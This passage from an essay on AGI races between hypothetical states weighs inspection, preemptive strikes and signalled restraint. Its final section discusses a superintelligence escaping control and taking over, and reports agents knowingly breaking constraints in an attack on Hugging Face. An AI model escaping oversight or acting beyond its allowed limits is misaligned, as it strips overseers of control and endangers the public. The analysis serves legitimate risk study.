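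The task also gets harder every year. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let superintelligence run on widely available hardware. If efficiency keeps tripling annually, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years, because 3⁵ = 243. Norland could slow this by keeping its methods secret, but in the end its inspectors would need access to ordinary office buildings. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections under the Baruch Plan even before it had a bomb.

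Aschenbrenner hopes that democracies could use their lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, as the United States did with nuclear non-proliferation. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either frighten China into accepting the rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The nuclear precedent is weak because non-proliferation left the Soviet and Chinese arsenals in place.

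Rivals might attack before they know whether AGI would let the leader dominate them. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state facing permanent inferiority could prefer a limited attack on the leader's data centres or chip factories, hoping that the war stayed small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and claims that the follower in an AGI race has no credible second strike, so waiting does not protect it as it did in the Cold War. This follows only if AGI brings absolute domination, which Fearon denies, because Sudland can safely wait if its submarines would survive.

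Sudland's leaders may doubt their submarines, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this doubt alone could undermine deterrence. It would also be hard to tell when a rival had built the first superintelligence. According to the Modern War Institute article, there would probably be no sign like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. A government could miss the event, or attack because of a false alarm.

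*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the capabilities behind a decisive advantage speculative, but takes the fear of them seriously. It discusses ways for a leading state to show that it would not use AI to destroy other countries' independence. For example, the state could write respect for their sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI should behave, or use hardware that prevents its AI from having certain abilities. Rivals would still have to believe that the state could not secretly reverse these measures.

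### Whether anyone would control the winning AI

Even if Norland's AI did exactly what it was told, it might obey only a few people. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that democratic checks would probably not survive this. Those few people could then rule the world in Norland's name, while most Norlanders had no say.

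The AI might also stop obeying anyone. Earlier weapons could fail, explode by accident or fall into enemy hands, but none could use the advantage for its own purposes. The case for racing assumes that a superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of any great power. Katzke and Futerman argue that it could then also defeat those of the state that built it.

Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with superintelligence might replace this anarchy with a hierarchy, but warn that an AI that escaped control could put itself at the top. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in the subtitle of an essay announced on the website *Keep the Future Human*, writing that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it".

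The evidence so far comes from much weaker systems. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, as an example of AI knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain it. The incident shows that developers cannot yet reliably keep their agents within limits, but not that a later system would try to take over a country or succeed.

A war could make it harder for Norland to keep control of its AI. The Modern War Institute article warns that false data could damage an AI's safeguards if they depend on how it perceives the world. Decoys and faked signals are among the best ways to hide nuclear weapons from an AI. By using them to protect its submarines, Sudland might therefore make Norland's AI more likely to escape control, which would endanger both countries.
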